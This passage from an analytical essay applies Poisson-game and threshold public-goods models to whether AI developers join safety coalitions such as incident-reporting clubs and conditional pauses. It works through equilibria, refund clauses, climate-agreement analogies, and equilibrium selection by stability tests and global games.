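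If the cost of joining exceeds 1/e, a developer is never pivotal often enough to justify joining, so the only equilibrium is that nobody joins. At a cost of 0.4, for example, the coalition would never form, even though two members could provide a total benefit of 6 to an average field of six developers at a combined cost of 0.8.

In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study the same payoffs when everybody knows the number of players. For any threshold above one and below the size of the group, they find either one or three symmetric equilibria, except at a few borderline costs. As the group grows, the best of these approaches the best equilibrium of the Poisson game. Their result also confirms that once the expected field is large enough, making it larger changes neither the expected number of joiners nor the chance of success.

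The low-participation equilibrium is a poor forecast because it is unstable. If developers expected slightly more than 0.259 others to join, joining would be better than staying out, so more would join until *L* reached 2.543. If they expected slightly fewer, participation would fall to zero. Nöldeke and Peña make the corresponding point about their own game. In the standard evolutionary models, where players gradually switch to whichever action has the higher payoff, its middle equilibrium is unstable and the other two are stable.

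Nöldeke and Peña then concentrate on the high-participation equilibrium because it is stable and is the best a group can do without assigning roles. Neither reason rules out the equilibrium in which nobody joins, which is just as stable. Their choice makes sense for asking how well a group could do, but forecasting what developers would do also requires a reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

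In one alternative, which Nöldeke and Peña attribute to David Myatt and Chris Wallace, short-sighted players repeat the game, and the pattern that survives occasional disturbances is selected. That pattern has a fixed set of contributors, so the good is provided either always or never. But this requires the same players to meet repeatedly and to recognise one another's roles, which anonymous developers can't do. Another approach gives each player a slightly different private estimate of the payoffs, but it usually requires joining to become more attractive as more others join, and above *L* = 1 it becomes less attractive.

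Committed joiners can determine the equilibrium more directly. A coalition of one achieves nothing, but if there are more than 0.259 committed joiners on average, a second member is likely enough to make joining worthwhile. It is then no longer an equilibrium for all strategic developers to stay out. In the earlier example, with averages of one committed joiner, one committed outsider and four strategic developers, only the high-participation equilibrium remains. The strategic developers join with probability 0.39, which again brings the average number of joiners to 2.543.

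### Asking for more members

Raising the threshold makes the number of players matter much more. The table below gives the chance that the coalition forms in the best symmetric equilibrium, with the cost still at 0.2. In one column everybody knows there are exactly six developers, and in the other the number is Poisson with mean six.

| Members needed (*w*) | Exactly six developers | Poisson, mean six |
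|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0 |

With six known developers, a coalition that needs five can work very well, even though nobody has an assigned role. Each developer joins with probability 0.95 and is pivotal 20 percent of the time, which just covers the cost of 0.2. In the Poisson game the same coalition never forms, because the number of developers who join varies too much for any of them to be pivotal often enough. The chance that exactly four others join is highest when *L* = 4, and even then it is only 0.195. Reducing the cost to 0.19 would bring back an equilibrium in which developers join.

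Publishing the number of developers, without their names, would restore some of the lost cooperation. The field contains exactly five or six developers 32 percent of the time. If the developers knew the number, then in either case there would be an equilibrium in which the coalition formed with probability 0.97 or more. Larger fields might also have such an equilibrium, but the coalition would remain impossible in fields of four or fewer.

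Cooperation can fail when there are too many developers, even if their number is known. Nöldeke and Peña give an example in which six contributors are needed and contributing costs 0.2. Groups of up to 22 players can provide the good, but in larger groups the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. They prove that in the best symmetric equilibrium, both the expected payoff and the chance of success fall as the group grows, until cooperation either collapses or approaches the Poisson limit. Success becomes less likely because each player contributes less often, which outweighs the increase in potential contributors.

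This qualifies a much older result from *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), which introduced this family of games and found that mixed-strategy equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows large. Nöldeke and Peña agree that each player's probability of contributing falls to zero. But if the threshold is a fixed number and the cost is low enough, the group keeps a positive chance of success, like the 72 percent in the two-member example. If the threshold is instead a fixed share of the group, cooperation eventually fails at any positive cost. A commitment that needs two developers to pool their reports would thus be more likely to keep succeeding as the number of developers grows than one that needs a third of all developers.

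These comparisons assume that everyone has the same costs and benefits, but AI developers plainly differ in both. Nöldeke and Peña doubt that their proofs would extend to players with private costs. They point to a model of open-source software in which one volunteer is enough and costs and benefits are private. In that model, larger groups are better off, although group size has an ambiguous effect on the chance of success. Larger groups probably do better because they are more likely to include someone who can do the job at low cost. If developers' costs of commitment differ a lot, uncertainty about the number of developers may do less damage than the table suggests.

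### Paying only if the coalition forms

A developer that joins alone when a coalition needs two members bears a cost of 0.2 and gets nothing. This happens to some developer one time in five in the high-participation equilibrium. A contract could prevent this loss by making members bear the cost only if at least two developers join.

With this clause, joining gains a developer 1 − *c* if exactly one other joins, and loses it *c* if two or more others do. If nobody else joins, it makes no difference. The average gain is

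(1 − c) P(X = 1) − c P(X ≥ 2) = P(X = 1) − c P(X ≥ 1)

In the Poisson game, P(X = 1) is *L*e⁻ᴸ and P(X ≥ 1) is 1 − e⁻ᴸ. Setting the gain to zero and multiplying through by eᴸ gives

L / (eᴸ − 1) = c

The left side is close to 1 when *L* is very small and falls steadily towards zero as *L* rises, so the equation has exactly one positive solution for any cost *c* between 0 and 1, provided the expected field is large enough. For *c* = 0.2, the solution is *L* ≈ 2.66. With an expected field of six, *L* reaches this value when each developer joins with probability 0.44, and the coalition then forms 74 percent of the time.

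That is hardly better than the 72 percent in the best equilibrium without the clause. The clause's main advantage is that it removes the low-participation equilibrium and makes the equilibrium in which nobody joins fragile. A developer that is certain nobody else will join is indifferent, because it would lose nothing by signing, so nobody joining is still technically an equilibrium. But if the developer sees even a tiny chance that somebody else will join, it strictly prefers to join, because it is then much more likely to have one partner than two or more.

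Any positive share of committed joiners therefore removes the equilibrium. If one developer in a hundred were a committed joiner, an expected field of six would contain 0.06 committed joiners on average. A strategic developer that expected no other strategic developer to join would still gain about 0.045 by joining. Others would join for the same reason until the average number of joiners reached 2.66. Without the clause, removing the equilibrium would require more than 0.259 committed joiners on average, or 4.3 percent of the field.

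The clause also allows the coalition to form when commitments have a higher cost. At a cost of 0.5, the coalition never forms without the clause, because 0.5 is above 1/e. With the clause, *L* is about 1.26 and the coalition forms 36 percent of the time.

Palfrey and Rosenthal had already compared the two rules for a fixed number of players, calling the conditional version a refund. They found that every mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people are expected to contribute, much as 2.54 rises to 2.66 here. When players don't randomise, every equilibrium without a refund is still an equilibrium with one, and the refund may add others. For example, if three members are needed and only one developer has signed, that developer gives up nothing and no single outsider could complete the coalition, so nobody has a reason to change. A refund can therefore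 add equilibria in which a coalition of named developers fails to form. This kind of equilibrium, in which a particular developer signs and the others don't, is impossible in a Poisson game.

*Private provision of discrete public goods* (Makris, 2009) combines a refund with cost-sharing and a Poisson number of players. Makris finds that the distribution of total contributions is unique if everyone thinks that some players may be "warm-glow" altruists, who enjoy the act of giving. The altruists probably play much the same role as the committed joiners above, by preventing players from being certain that nobody else will contribute.

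As Nöldeke and Peña describe Makris's rule, the group collects only what the threshold number of contributors would have paid, and splits it among everyone who joined. In the two-member example, four joiners would each pay 0.1 instead of 0.2. The equilibrium condition becomes

eᴸ = 1 + L + L² / (2c)

With *c* = 0.2, the positive solution is *L* ≈ 3.62, still well below six, and the coalition forms 88 percent of the time. Cost-sharing helps because a developer that turns out not to be needed wastes less.

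How far AI developers could use such rules depends on what they give up. A fee for a reporting system is easy to return or share, but months lost to a slowdown are not. A refund clause for a pacing commitment would therefore have to delay the slowdown until enough developers had signed. It would also need a reliable count of members, because a developer that signed but secretly carried on could complete the required number and leave an honest partner to slow down for nothing.

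### What climate-agreement models add

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which a country benefits from emission cuts whether or not it makes any itself. In the standard model, *N* identical countries each decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then decide together whether to cut their emissions. Each country's cut is worth 1 to every country and costs the country making it *C*, which lies between 1 and *N*. No country would cut alone, but the members of a coalition will agree to cut if there are at least *C* of them.

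If *C* = 3.2, the agreement needs four members, and it gets exactly four when countries don't randomise. A fifth country would lose 2.2 by joining and wouldn't change what the other four do. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, so each has a reason to stay. The model predicts how many countries join but not which ones. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, instead have every country join with the same probability. They argue that the first prediction doesn't explain how identical countries decide who joins, and that real negotiations can fail or succeed by chance. They cite Richard Benedick, an American negotiator of several environmental treaties, who objected to academics treating the process as mechanical.

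The model has a built-in refund, since members don't cut emissions, and so pay nothing, if too few countries join. Accordingly, Hong and Karp find that nobody joining is one equilibrium and that there is exactly one other symmetric equilibrium, unless *C* is a whole number. In their limiting case of very many countries, membership follows a Poisson distribution. When two members are enough, its mean *L* solves the equation above with *C* − 1 in place of *c*, *L* / (eᴸ − 1) = *C* − 1. A country that joins unnecessarily loses *C* − 1, because it pays *C* but gains 1 from its own cut. A treaty with *C* = 1.2 would therefore average 2.66 members and succeed 74 percent of the time.

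Most of their results are less encouraging. Whenever *C* is above 2, expected membership is below the number the agreement needs. Expected membership approaches the full set of countries only when *C* falls very close to 1. With ten countries, each joins with a probability above one half only if *C* is below about 1.018, and with twenty only if it is below about 1.00004.

Lower costs don't always increase participation either. As *C* falls from 3.1 to just under 3, the required number of members drops from four to three. A third member's net gain is then only 3 − *C*, which is close to zero, so the joining probability falls nearly to zero. The probability rises again as *C* falls further. In the simpler game for developers, where the threshold is fixed, a lower cost always increases participation in the best equilibrium. For instance, halving *c* to 0.1 raises the two-member coalition's chance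 of forming from 0.72 to 0.87.

Hong and Karp also let countries invest beforehand in technology that makes emission cuts cheaper for everyone. In their example with twenty countries, *C* is 5.99 if none invests and 1.005 if all do. Investment by all of them reduces membership from six to two if countries don't randomise over joining, but raises expected membership from 0.018 to 6.54 if they do. Whether the model supports investment therefore depends on whether countries are assumed to be able to settle who joins.

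The investment stage then has multiple equilibria again. With an investment cost of 0.11, there are equilibria in which none, four, eight or all twenty countries invest. Total welfare is highest when all twenty invest, but even then it is only about 122 out of a possible 378. The same could happen with AI safety tools that any developer may use, if the tools reduce the cost of joining a commitment and each developer's decision to fund them depends on whether others will.

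Randomising also exposes countries to risk that would not exist if membership were fixed. In Hong and Karp (2014), *International Environmental Agreements with endogenous or exogenous risk*, greater risk aversion increases expected participation when the risk comes from uncertainty about who will join. It can reduce participation when countries don't randomise and the risk comes from uncertainty about the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. For AI developers, the source of uncertainty may therefore matter as much as the degree of risk aversion.

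Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, again assume that countries don't randomise, but let them renegotiate. In each period, any country can end the existing agreement. The countries then form a new one, whose members nobody knows in advance. This uncertainty gives members of a small, ineffective agreement a reason to abandon it, since they may benefit from the next one without joining. Patient countries can eventually reach a large agreement and keep it.

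Whether they do so depends on their beliefs. Members who are too confident that another large agreement would soon follow will leave the present one, hoping to free-ride, while members who are too pessimistic will keep a mediocre agreement rather than try again. Karp and Sakamoto call the range in between "sober optimism". They find that the rules of negotiation limit what countries can believe but do not determine it, so their model explains how a good outcome can last but does not select it over other outcomes.

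### Several equilibria among competing producers

In the one-member coalition, joining is a strategic substitute throughout, and the Poisson game has a single equilibrium. When there are only two actions, multiple equilibria require some range in which joining becomes more attractive as others join, because a gain that falls steadily can cross zero only once. With more actions, there can be several symmetric equilibria even when an increase in rivals' output normally leads a firm to produce less.

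*Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022) studies firms that choose how much to produce without knowing how many competitors they have. The price is 1 minus total output, or zero if output exceeds 1, and production costs nothing. If the number of firms is known, each normally produces less when its rivals produce more, and the usual symmetric prediction for six firms is an output of 1/7 each, or about 0.143.

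When the number of firms is Poisson with mean six, there are three equilibria, with each firm producing about 0.272, 0.224 or 0.193. There is more than one because the price cannot fall below zero. If every firm produces 0.272, three rivals are enough to drive the price to zero, so a firm makes money only if it has two or fewer. It therefore chooses its output for those cases alone, and produces a lot because it has few rivals in them. If every firm produces 0.193, the price stays positive with up to four rivals, so a firm also has to plan for more crowded markets and produces less.

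Each equilibrium thus corresponds to a different number of rivals that the firms expect the market to support. The number of equilibria tends to grow with the expected number of firms. There is one equilibrium when the mean number of firms is 1, two when it is 2, three when it is 10, and at least five when it is 15. All firms prefer the equilibria with lower output, while consumers prefer those with higher output. When the mean is 3 or more, firms produce more in every equilibrium than they would if they knew how many firms were in the market.

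This overproduction depends on a firm losing little when the market is crowded. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that it persists when production costs are small, but when costs are substantial, a firm has to take into account the chance of many rivals, because it would lose money if there were many. For a fixed cost per unit, as the expected number of firms grows, output approaches what it would be if the number of firms were known.

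An AI race might have a similar feature if a developer thinks its own pace makes no difference once there are many rivals. It would then choose its pace for the case where there are few, and would race if speed is most valuable in that case. This is an analogy, not a result about AI developers, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a choice of pace as a decision to join or stay out. A developer that can choose among many speeds may face several stable outcomes where the two-action model predicts one.

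## Coalitions that need enough members or need everyone

The incident-reporting system protected every developer, so each had a reason to leave the work to others. That reason disappears if only members benefit, for instance because they share their reports only with each other. Joining then never becomes less attractive as membership grows.

De Sinopoli and colleagues study a game like this in which the number of players follows a Poisson distribution. In their example, people decide whether to subscribe to an online platform for conversation in a foreign language. Subscribing is worth the cost only if others subscribe too. The examples below replace subscribers with AI developers but keep the paper's numbers where it gives them.

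A developer that stays out gets a payoff of *v*, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. A developer that joins gets 1 if at least *k* others join and 0 otherwise. Each developer is a committed joiner with probability *r*, a committed outsider with probability *s*, and strategic with probability *p* = 1 − *r* − *s*.

### Three ranges of field size

Let *L* again be the expected number of joiners. By environmental equivalence, a strategic developer expects *L* others to join, so its expected payoff from joining is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean *L* is at least *k*. This probability rises steadily from 0 towards 1 as *L* grows, and it equals *v* at exactly one value, *L\**. A strategic developer joins if it expects more than *L\** others to join and stays out if it expects fewer.

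Strategic developers can move *L* only within limits. If they all stay out, only the committed joiners are left and *L* = *nr*. If they all join, *L* = *n*(*r* + *p*). There are therefore two critical field sizes:

n₁ = L\* / (r + p)  and  n₂ = L\* / r

When *n* is below *n*₁, joining doesn't pay even if every strategic developer joins, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to stay out. When *n* is above *n*₂, the committed joiners alone make joining worthwhile, so the only equilibrium is for all strategic developers to join. Between the two sizes, a strategic developer wants to do whatever it expects the other strategic developers to do, so "all join" and "all stay out" are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, strategic developers join with the probability that makes *L* equal *L\**. At exactly *n*₁ or *n*₂, there are two equilibria.

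De Sinopoli and colleagues take *v* = 0.6, *r* = *s* = 1/7 and *p* = 5/7. If one other member is enough, the payoff from joining is 1 − e⁻ᴸ, which equals 0.6 at *L\** = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916. Dividing *L\** by 6/7 gives *n*₁ ≈ 1.07, and dividing it by 1/7 gives *n*₂ ≈ 6.41.

If two others are needed, the condition becomes

1 − e⁻ᴸ(1 + L) = 0.6

The solution is *L\** ≈ 2.02, which gives a range from about 2.36 to 14.16. The paper does not include this range or the later rows of the table, but they follow from its formulas.

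| Others needed (*k*) | Only staying out if *n* is below | Only joining if *n* is above | Expected field of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 6.41 | Three equilibria |
| 2 | 2.36 | 14.16 | Three equilibria |
| 3 | 3.62 | 21.7 | Three equilibria |
| 4 | 4.87 | 29.2 | Three equilibria |
| 5 | 6.11 | 36.7 | Only staying out |

With six developers expected, there are therefore several equilibria whether one other member is needed or two. If one is needed, a strategic developer gets 0.994 on average when all strategic developers join. When all the other strategic developers stay out, it would get 0.576 by joining, slightly less than the 0.6 it gets by staying out too. If two others are needed, the two payoffs from joining are 0.964 and 0.212. In the third equilibrium, each strategic developer joins with probability 1.4 percent if one other member is needed and 27 percent if two are.

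In every row *n*₂ is six times *n*₁, because their ratio, (*r* + *p*) / *r*, depends only on the shares of each type. Making the commitment less burdensome or lowering the required number reduces *n*₁ and *n*₂ by the same proportion. Replacing some strategic developers with committed joiners lowers *n*₂ without changing *n*₁.

There would still be a range of *n* with several equilibria if benefits rose gradually with membership, which the general version of the model allows. For example, if joining brings a benefit of 0.5 with exactly one other member and 1 with two or more, there are several equilibria for *n* between about 1.71 and 10.26.

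### Why committed joiners matter

If *r* = 0, a developer that expects all strategic developers to stay out expects no partners. It would get nothing from joining, so "all stay out" remains an equilibrium however large the field is. In the formula *n*₂ = *L\** / *r*, *n*₂ grows without limit as *r* approaches zero.

Even a small share of committed joiners changes this, though the field may need to be very large. If one developer in a hundred is a committed joiner and one other member is enough, joining becomes the only equilibrium when the expected field exceeds about 92 developers. The result depends on how many committed joiners a developer expects. An average of 0.916 is enough here because it gives a 60 percent chance that at least one exists.

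With six developers expected, the paper's shares give an average of 0.857 committed joiners, slightly too few to remove the equilibrium in which strategic developers stay out. Raising the committed joiners' share from 14.3 to 15.3 percent would remove it. If two others were needed, more than a third of developers would have to be committed joiners.

An older result covers the lower end of the range. Makris (2008), in *Complementarities and Macroeconomics*, found that a Poisson game with strategic complements has only one equilibrium if the expected number of players is small enough. Ioannou and Makris (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, state the condition for a game in which players pay a non-refundable fee for the chance of a larger cash prize. Each player who paid gets the prize if at least *a* players pay, where *a* is more than one. Nobody pays in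 the only equilibrium if

P(at least a − 1 others) ≤ fee / prize

where the probability assumes that every other player pays. The ratio on the right does the same job as *v*. Ioannou and Makris add that this equilibrium is unique in pure strategies, meaning those without randomisation, and that several equilibria appear when the condition fails. In the developers' game the restriction to pure strategies makes no difference, apart from ties. If joining isn't worthwhile when all the others join, it can't be worthwhile when they join only some of the time.

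This version has no committed joiners or outsiders. With *v* = 0.6, the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay out when *n* is below a threshold, which is 0.92 if one other member is needed, 2.02 if two are, and 6.29 if six are. So "small" means small compared with the required membership. A field expected to contain six developers can be too small for a coalition of seven, even though it will sometimes contain seven or more.

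Makris's condition is therefore useful for identifying coalitions that cannot work. It does not guarantee that a large field of developers will join, because without committed joiners the equilibrium in which everyone stays out is still possible.

### When nobody may stay out

A unanimity coalition benefits its members only if nobody stays out. De Sinopoli and colleagues say that their analysis also covers games in which joining becomes less attractive as more players stay out, but that the effect of field size is reversed in them.

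In Kalai's model of a racketeering case, a prosecutor privately offers each suspect a choice between confessing and denying the crime. If everyone denies it, each suspect gets 1. If anyone confesses, those who confessed get 0 and those who denied get −5. Denying corresponds to joining a coalition that needs everyone, and a suspect should deny only if the chance that nobody else confesses is above 5/6. If each suspect has a one-in-seven chance of being certain to confess, and the expected number of suspects is above about 1.28, the only equilibrium is for the rest to confess too. Kalai remarks that prosecutors' preference for a large number of conspirators is not surprising.

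For developers, let *M* be the expected number that stay out. The chance that none of the others stays out is e⁻ᴹ, so with *v* = 0.6 a strategic developer joins if *M* is below ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.511. If all strategic developers stay out, *M* = *n*(*s* + *p*) = 6*n*/7. If they all join, only the committed outsiders remain and *M* = *n*/7. The two critical sizes are therefore

0.511 / (6/7) ≈ 0.60  and  0.511 / (1/7) ≈ 3.58

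Joining is the only equilibrium for strategic developers when *n* is below about 0.60, and staying out is the only one when *n* is above about 3.58. Between these values, both are equilibria, and there is a third in which strategic developers randomise. When *n* = 2, for example, they join with probability 0.84 in this third equilibrium.

The lowest range has little to do with cooperation. When the expected number of developers is 0.6, a participant has a 55 percent chance of having no rivals, so it can hardly lose by promising to slow down if everyone else does.

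When the expected number of developers is six, all the strategic ones stay out. Even if they were all willing to join, the chance that there are no committed outsiders would be only e^(−6/7) ≈ 0.42, below the 0.6 a developer needs. For joining to be an equilibrium, either the share of committed outsiders would have to fall from 14.3 percent to about 8.5 percent, or *v* would have to be below 0.42. Converting strategic developers into committed joiners wouldn't help, because the share of committed outsiders would stay the same.

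If *s* = 0, joining is an equilibrium however many developers there are, for the same reason that staying out is always an equilibrium in a critical-mass coalition without committed joiners. If *s* is even slightly above zero, a large enough group of developers almost certainly includes a committed outsider, so joining is no longer an equilibrium.

### Why the two coalitions differ

If everybody knows there are exactly six developers, a coalition that needs five others to join is the same as one that needs everyone to join. The two requirements differ when the number of developers is random. Suppose the number is Poisson with mean six and all strategic developers join. A participant then has a 58 percent chance of finding at least five other joiners and a 42 percent chance of finding that nobody stayed out. If the mean doubles to twelve, the chance of at least five other joiners rises to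 98 percent and the chance that nobody stayed out falls to 18 percent.

A larger field also changes how confident developers need to be in one another. If a coalition needs two other members, a strategic developer joins when it expects at least 34 percent of the others to join in a field that averages six developers, or at least 10 percent in one that averages twenty. If the coalition needs everyone, the developer joins when it expects no more than 8.5 percent to stay out in the smaller field, or 2.6 percent in the larger one.

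Cheating also does far more damage to the unanimity coalition. Suppose each joiner independently has a one-in-ten chance of secretly failing to comply. By the decomposition property, the numbers of honest joiners and cheats follow separate Poisson distributions. If one honest partner is enough, the critical-mass range shifts only slightly, from 1.07–6.41 to 1.19–7.13. But in a unanimity coalition, a cheat does as much harm as an outsider. In the expected field of six, the chance that nobody stays out or cheats falls from 42 to 25 percent. Even with no committed outsiders, it would be only 55 percent, so joining still wouldn't be worthwhile.

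Allowing for a single holdout makes a large difference. If members benefit as long as at most one developer stays out, and nobody cheats, the condition becomes e⁻ᴹ(1 + *M*) = 0.6, which gives *M* ≈ 1.38. There are then several equilibria for *n* between about 1.61 and 9.63. With six developers expected, staying out is therefore no longer the only equilibrium, and developers could join.

### Which AI commitments resemble each

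Developers rarely state how many members a commitment needs to be worth keeping, so deciding which kind it resembles takes some judgement. The private sharing of incident reports is probably a critical-mass coalition, because two developers can learn from each other's accidents even if a dozen others keep theirs secret. A common auditing standard may be another, if customers start to recognise it once several large companies use it.

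A conditional pause like the one Hassabis described looks more like a unanimity coalition, because a single fast rival may make it pointless. A developer far ahead of the rest might not insist that everyone join, since it could ignore a slow holdout for some time.

The White House accord doesn't seem to be a unanimity coalition, since the six signatories went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon. This makes sense for an agreement about auditing, because a company that refuses to hire an auditor gains little or no advantage over one that does. It is less clear whether the accord needs a critical mass. Each company may have had its own reasons to sign, such as good relations with the government, in which case the number of other signatories didn't matter.

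When Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others, it behaved like a committed joiner whose identity everyone knew. If one partner is enough, such a developer removes the coordination problem, because joining then yields a payoff of 1 for certain. An anonymous committed joiner who exists only with some probability reduces the problem much less. OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic, but we can't tell from the pledge whether OpenAI was waiting for a partner or would have made the same promise alone.

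Identifying particular companies has the opposite effect in a unanimity coalition. If everyone knows that a company exists and will refuse to join, the others gain nothing by joining, however willing they are. Redefining the coalition to leave that company out helps only if the members still benefit while the company carries on outside it.

Counting small developers also helps critical-mass coalitions and hurts unanimity coalitions. Suppose there are a hundred developers on average, with the same shares of each type. A critical-mass coalition that needs one or two others then has a single equilibrium, in which all strategic developers join. A unanimity coalition would be possible only if fewer than about one developer in two hundred were a committed outsider. So a pause that must include the developers of the "long tail" of small models Sacks described looks hopeless unless they can be compelled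 to join, whereas a reporting club would gain from inviting them.

Some commitments may need both partners and the absence of holdouts. Suppose that developers pause in order to do safety research together, and that this pays only if at least one other joins and nobody stays out. Because the numbers of joiners and outsiders are independent in a Poisson game, the two probabilities can be multiplied. If all strategic developers join, the payoff from joining is

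(1 − e^(−6n/7)) × e^(−n/7)

With the paper's parameters, this reaches 0.6 only when *n* is between about 1.7 and 3.0. Below that range, a developer is too likely to have no partner, and above it, the field is too likely to include an outsider. Staying out is an equilibrium for every value of *n*.

### Why stability does not pick an equilibrium

Economists have several tests, called refinements, for discarding implausible equilibria. The simplest is to reject equilibria in which any player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is never worse, whatever the other players do, and is sometimes better.

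De Sinopoli and González Pimienta (2007), in *Undominated (and) Perfect Equilibria in Poisson Games*, give an example that resembles the developers' game. Each player either stays at home, which pays 0, or goes out, which pays 1 if somebody else goes out and 0 otherwise. "Everybody stays at home" is an equilibrium but an implausible one, because going out never pays less than staying at home. But in the developers' game staying out pays 0.6, so a developer who joins alone does worse than one who stays out. Between *n*₁ and *n*₂, joining is better when many others join and staying out is better when few do, so neither strategy is dominated. Domination rules out an equilibrium only at the exact ends of the range, where it eliminates "all join" at *n*₁ and "all stay out" at *n*₂.

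Another approach is to test whether an equilibrium survives if players occasionally make mistakes. In ordinary games with a fixed list of players, the best-known version of this test, perfect equilibrium, also excludes dominated strategies. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta show that it doesn't always do so in Poisson games. In one of their examples, with two players on average, action *a* gives a certain payoff of e⁻², while action *b* gives 1 if exactly one other player chooses *a* and exactly one chooses *b*, and 0 otherwise. If the others choose each action half the time, *b* also gives e⁻² on average. It gives less against any other behaviour, so it is dominated, but it is still a best reply to players who use both actions.

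*Strategic stability in Poisson games* (De Sinopoli, Meroni and Pimienta, 2014) identifies which small disturbances a stability test for Poisson games should use, and uses them to define stable sets of equilibria. The disturbances change the average behaviour that players face. Roughly, a stable set is a minimal set of equilibria such that every slightly disturbed version of the game has an equilibrium close to the set. Stable sets always exist, exclude dominated strategies, and survive the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

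In the critical-mass game between *n*₁ and *n*₂, each of the three equilibria forms a stable set by itself. When all strategic developers join, or all stay out, each would strictly lose by switching, even after a small enough disturbance. The randomised equilibrium is stable because developers can offset such a disturbance by changing how often they join. With an expected field of six and two others needed, for example, strategic developers join 27.2 percent of the time. If one percent of them joined by mistake, the rest could lower their joining probability to 26.5 percent. The expected number of joiners would return to 2.02, and everyone would again be indifferent between joining and staying out.

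The randomised equilibrium is not stable in the evolutionary sense described earlier, but the other two are, and they are the ones that matter for predicting whether the coalition forms. Meroni and Pimienta (2017) prove in *The structure of Nash equilibria in Poisson games* that Poisson coordination games have only finitely many equilibria outside exceptional cases. This result helps little here, because a finite set of equilibria can still include both stable ones.

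These tests use arbitrarily small disturbances, so they don't measure how large a disturbance an equilibrium can withstand. For example, when the expected number of developers is six and one other member is enough, "all stay out" and "all join" both count as stable. Yet "all stay out" would unravel if slightly more than 1.4 percent of strategic developers joined by mistake, while "all join" would unravel only if nearly 99 percent of them stayed out by mistake.

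## How small differences in estimates select one outcome

Another method disturbs what players know, rather than what they do as in the stability tests. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance draws the payoffs from a known class of games and each player observes them with a small error. It shows that for two players with two actions each, only one outcome remains as the errors shrink towards zero.

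Two developers each decide whether to join a coalition. Joining is worth 1 if the other joins too and 0 otherwise, and staying out is worth *x*, which each developer can only estimate. A developer that estimates *x* at more than 1 stays out whatever its rival does. A developer whose estimate is exactly 1 also stays out. Its rival is as likely to have a higher estimate as a lower one, and would stay out with a higher one, so joining is worth at most 0.5 on average. Repeating this argument for successively lower estimates shows that a developer stays out whenever its estimate is above 0.5. Developers that estimate *x* below 0 always join, and working upwards from there in the same way shows that a developer joins whenever its estimate is below 0.5.

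John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called this equilibrium risk-dominant. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on global games, the risk-dominant action in a game with two players and two actions is roughly the best response for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) extends the argument to any number of identical players. In a stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if enough of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. The paper finds that players should act as though every possible number of cooperating opponents were equally likely. In the slowdown game with five known developers, each developer therefore assigns probability 1/5 to each possible number of others joining, from zero to four. It needs at least three others to join, which has probability 2/5, so it joins only if the payoff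 from staying out is below 0.4. That payoff is 0.6, so the method selects "all stay out".

Several older rules give slightly different results. Van Damme and Carlsson compare three of them with their own, and the last column of the table below shows the result of each of the four rules for the slowdown game.

| Rule | What a developer assumes about the other four | It joins if staying out pays less than |
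|---|---|---|
| Global game | Every number of joiners is equally likely | 0.40 |
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | Each joins independently, with probability 1 minus the payoff from staying out | 0.43 |
| Resistance (Güth and Kalkofen) | Each joins independently, with probability 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Unilateral deviation (Güth) | All four do the same thing | 0.50 |

With two players, all four rules give 0.5. Van Damme and Carlsson defend their own rule on the grounds that it follows from a fully specified game, whereas the others rest on assumptions about how players think. The choice of rule doesn't matter here, because all four predict that developers stay out at 0.6.

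To select one outcome, the errors must concern a fact that the players share. Suppose instead that six developers need everyone to join, staying out normally yields 0.6, and each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of a private reason to refuse. The chance that none of the other five has such a reason is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, which is above 0.6. Both joining and staying out are therefore still equilibria for developers without such a reason. Van Damme and Carlsson make this point with hunters who may each independently come across a hare.

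### Uncertainty about the expected field size

When developers do not know how many rivals they have, the expected field size *n* is a natural candidate for the shared fact to estimate. In the theorem of De Sinopoli and colleagues, players privately estimate *n*, and everything else is common knowledge. An AI developer might base its estimate on chip orders, job advertisements or rumours about funding.

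In the disturbed game, chance draws *n* from a wide interval, with all values equally likely. Each developer receives an estimate that differs from *n* by at most a small amount ε, and the errors are independent and uniform. Strategic developers decide after seeing their estimates, while committed joiners and committed outsiders ignore theirs. The actual number of developers is still Poisson with mean *n*, so even a perfect estimate of *n* would leave a developer unsure how many others there are.

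De Sinopoli and colleagues assume that a developer with an estimate of 2 and a maximum error of 0.1 considers every value of *n* from 1.9 to 2.1 equally likely. This seems to be an approximation. Being in the game is again evidence of a larger field, so the developer should consider 2.1 about a tenth more likely than 1.9. The discrepancy vanishes as the estimates become exact, so it should not affect the final cutoffs.

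Even such small errors can matter, because each developer has to consider what the others' estimates might be. Suppose that one other member is enough, *v* = 0.6, and the shares of the types are again *r* = *s* = 1/7 and *p* = 5/7. There are then several equilibria when *n* is between about 1.07 and 6.41. With a maximum error of 0.1, a developer with an estimate of 3 knows that *n* is at most 3.1. But another developer's estimate might then be 3.2, and that developer would have to allow for a third with an estimate of 3.4. After eighteen steps, the chain reaches an estimate of 6.6, at which joining is best whatever the other strategic developers do. About eleven steps in the other direction lead to an estimate at which staying out is always best. Every developer may be certain that *n* is close to 3, but this is not common knowledge. Van Damme and Carlsson call the effect of the extreme cases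 on those in between a "remote influence".

### Why only one equilibrium remains

De Sinopoli and colleagues prove that the disturbed game has essentially one equilibrium, in which strategic developers join if their estimates are above a single cutoff and stay out if they are below it. The exception is a developer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff, which may do either.

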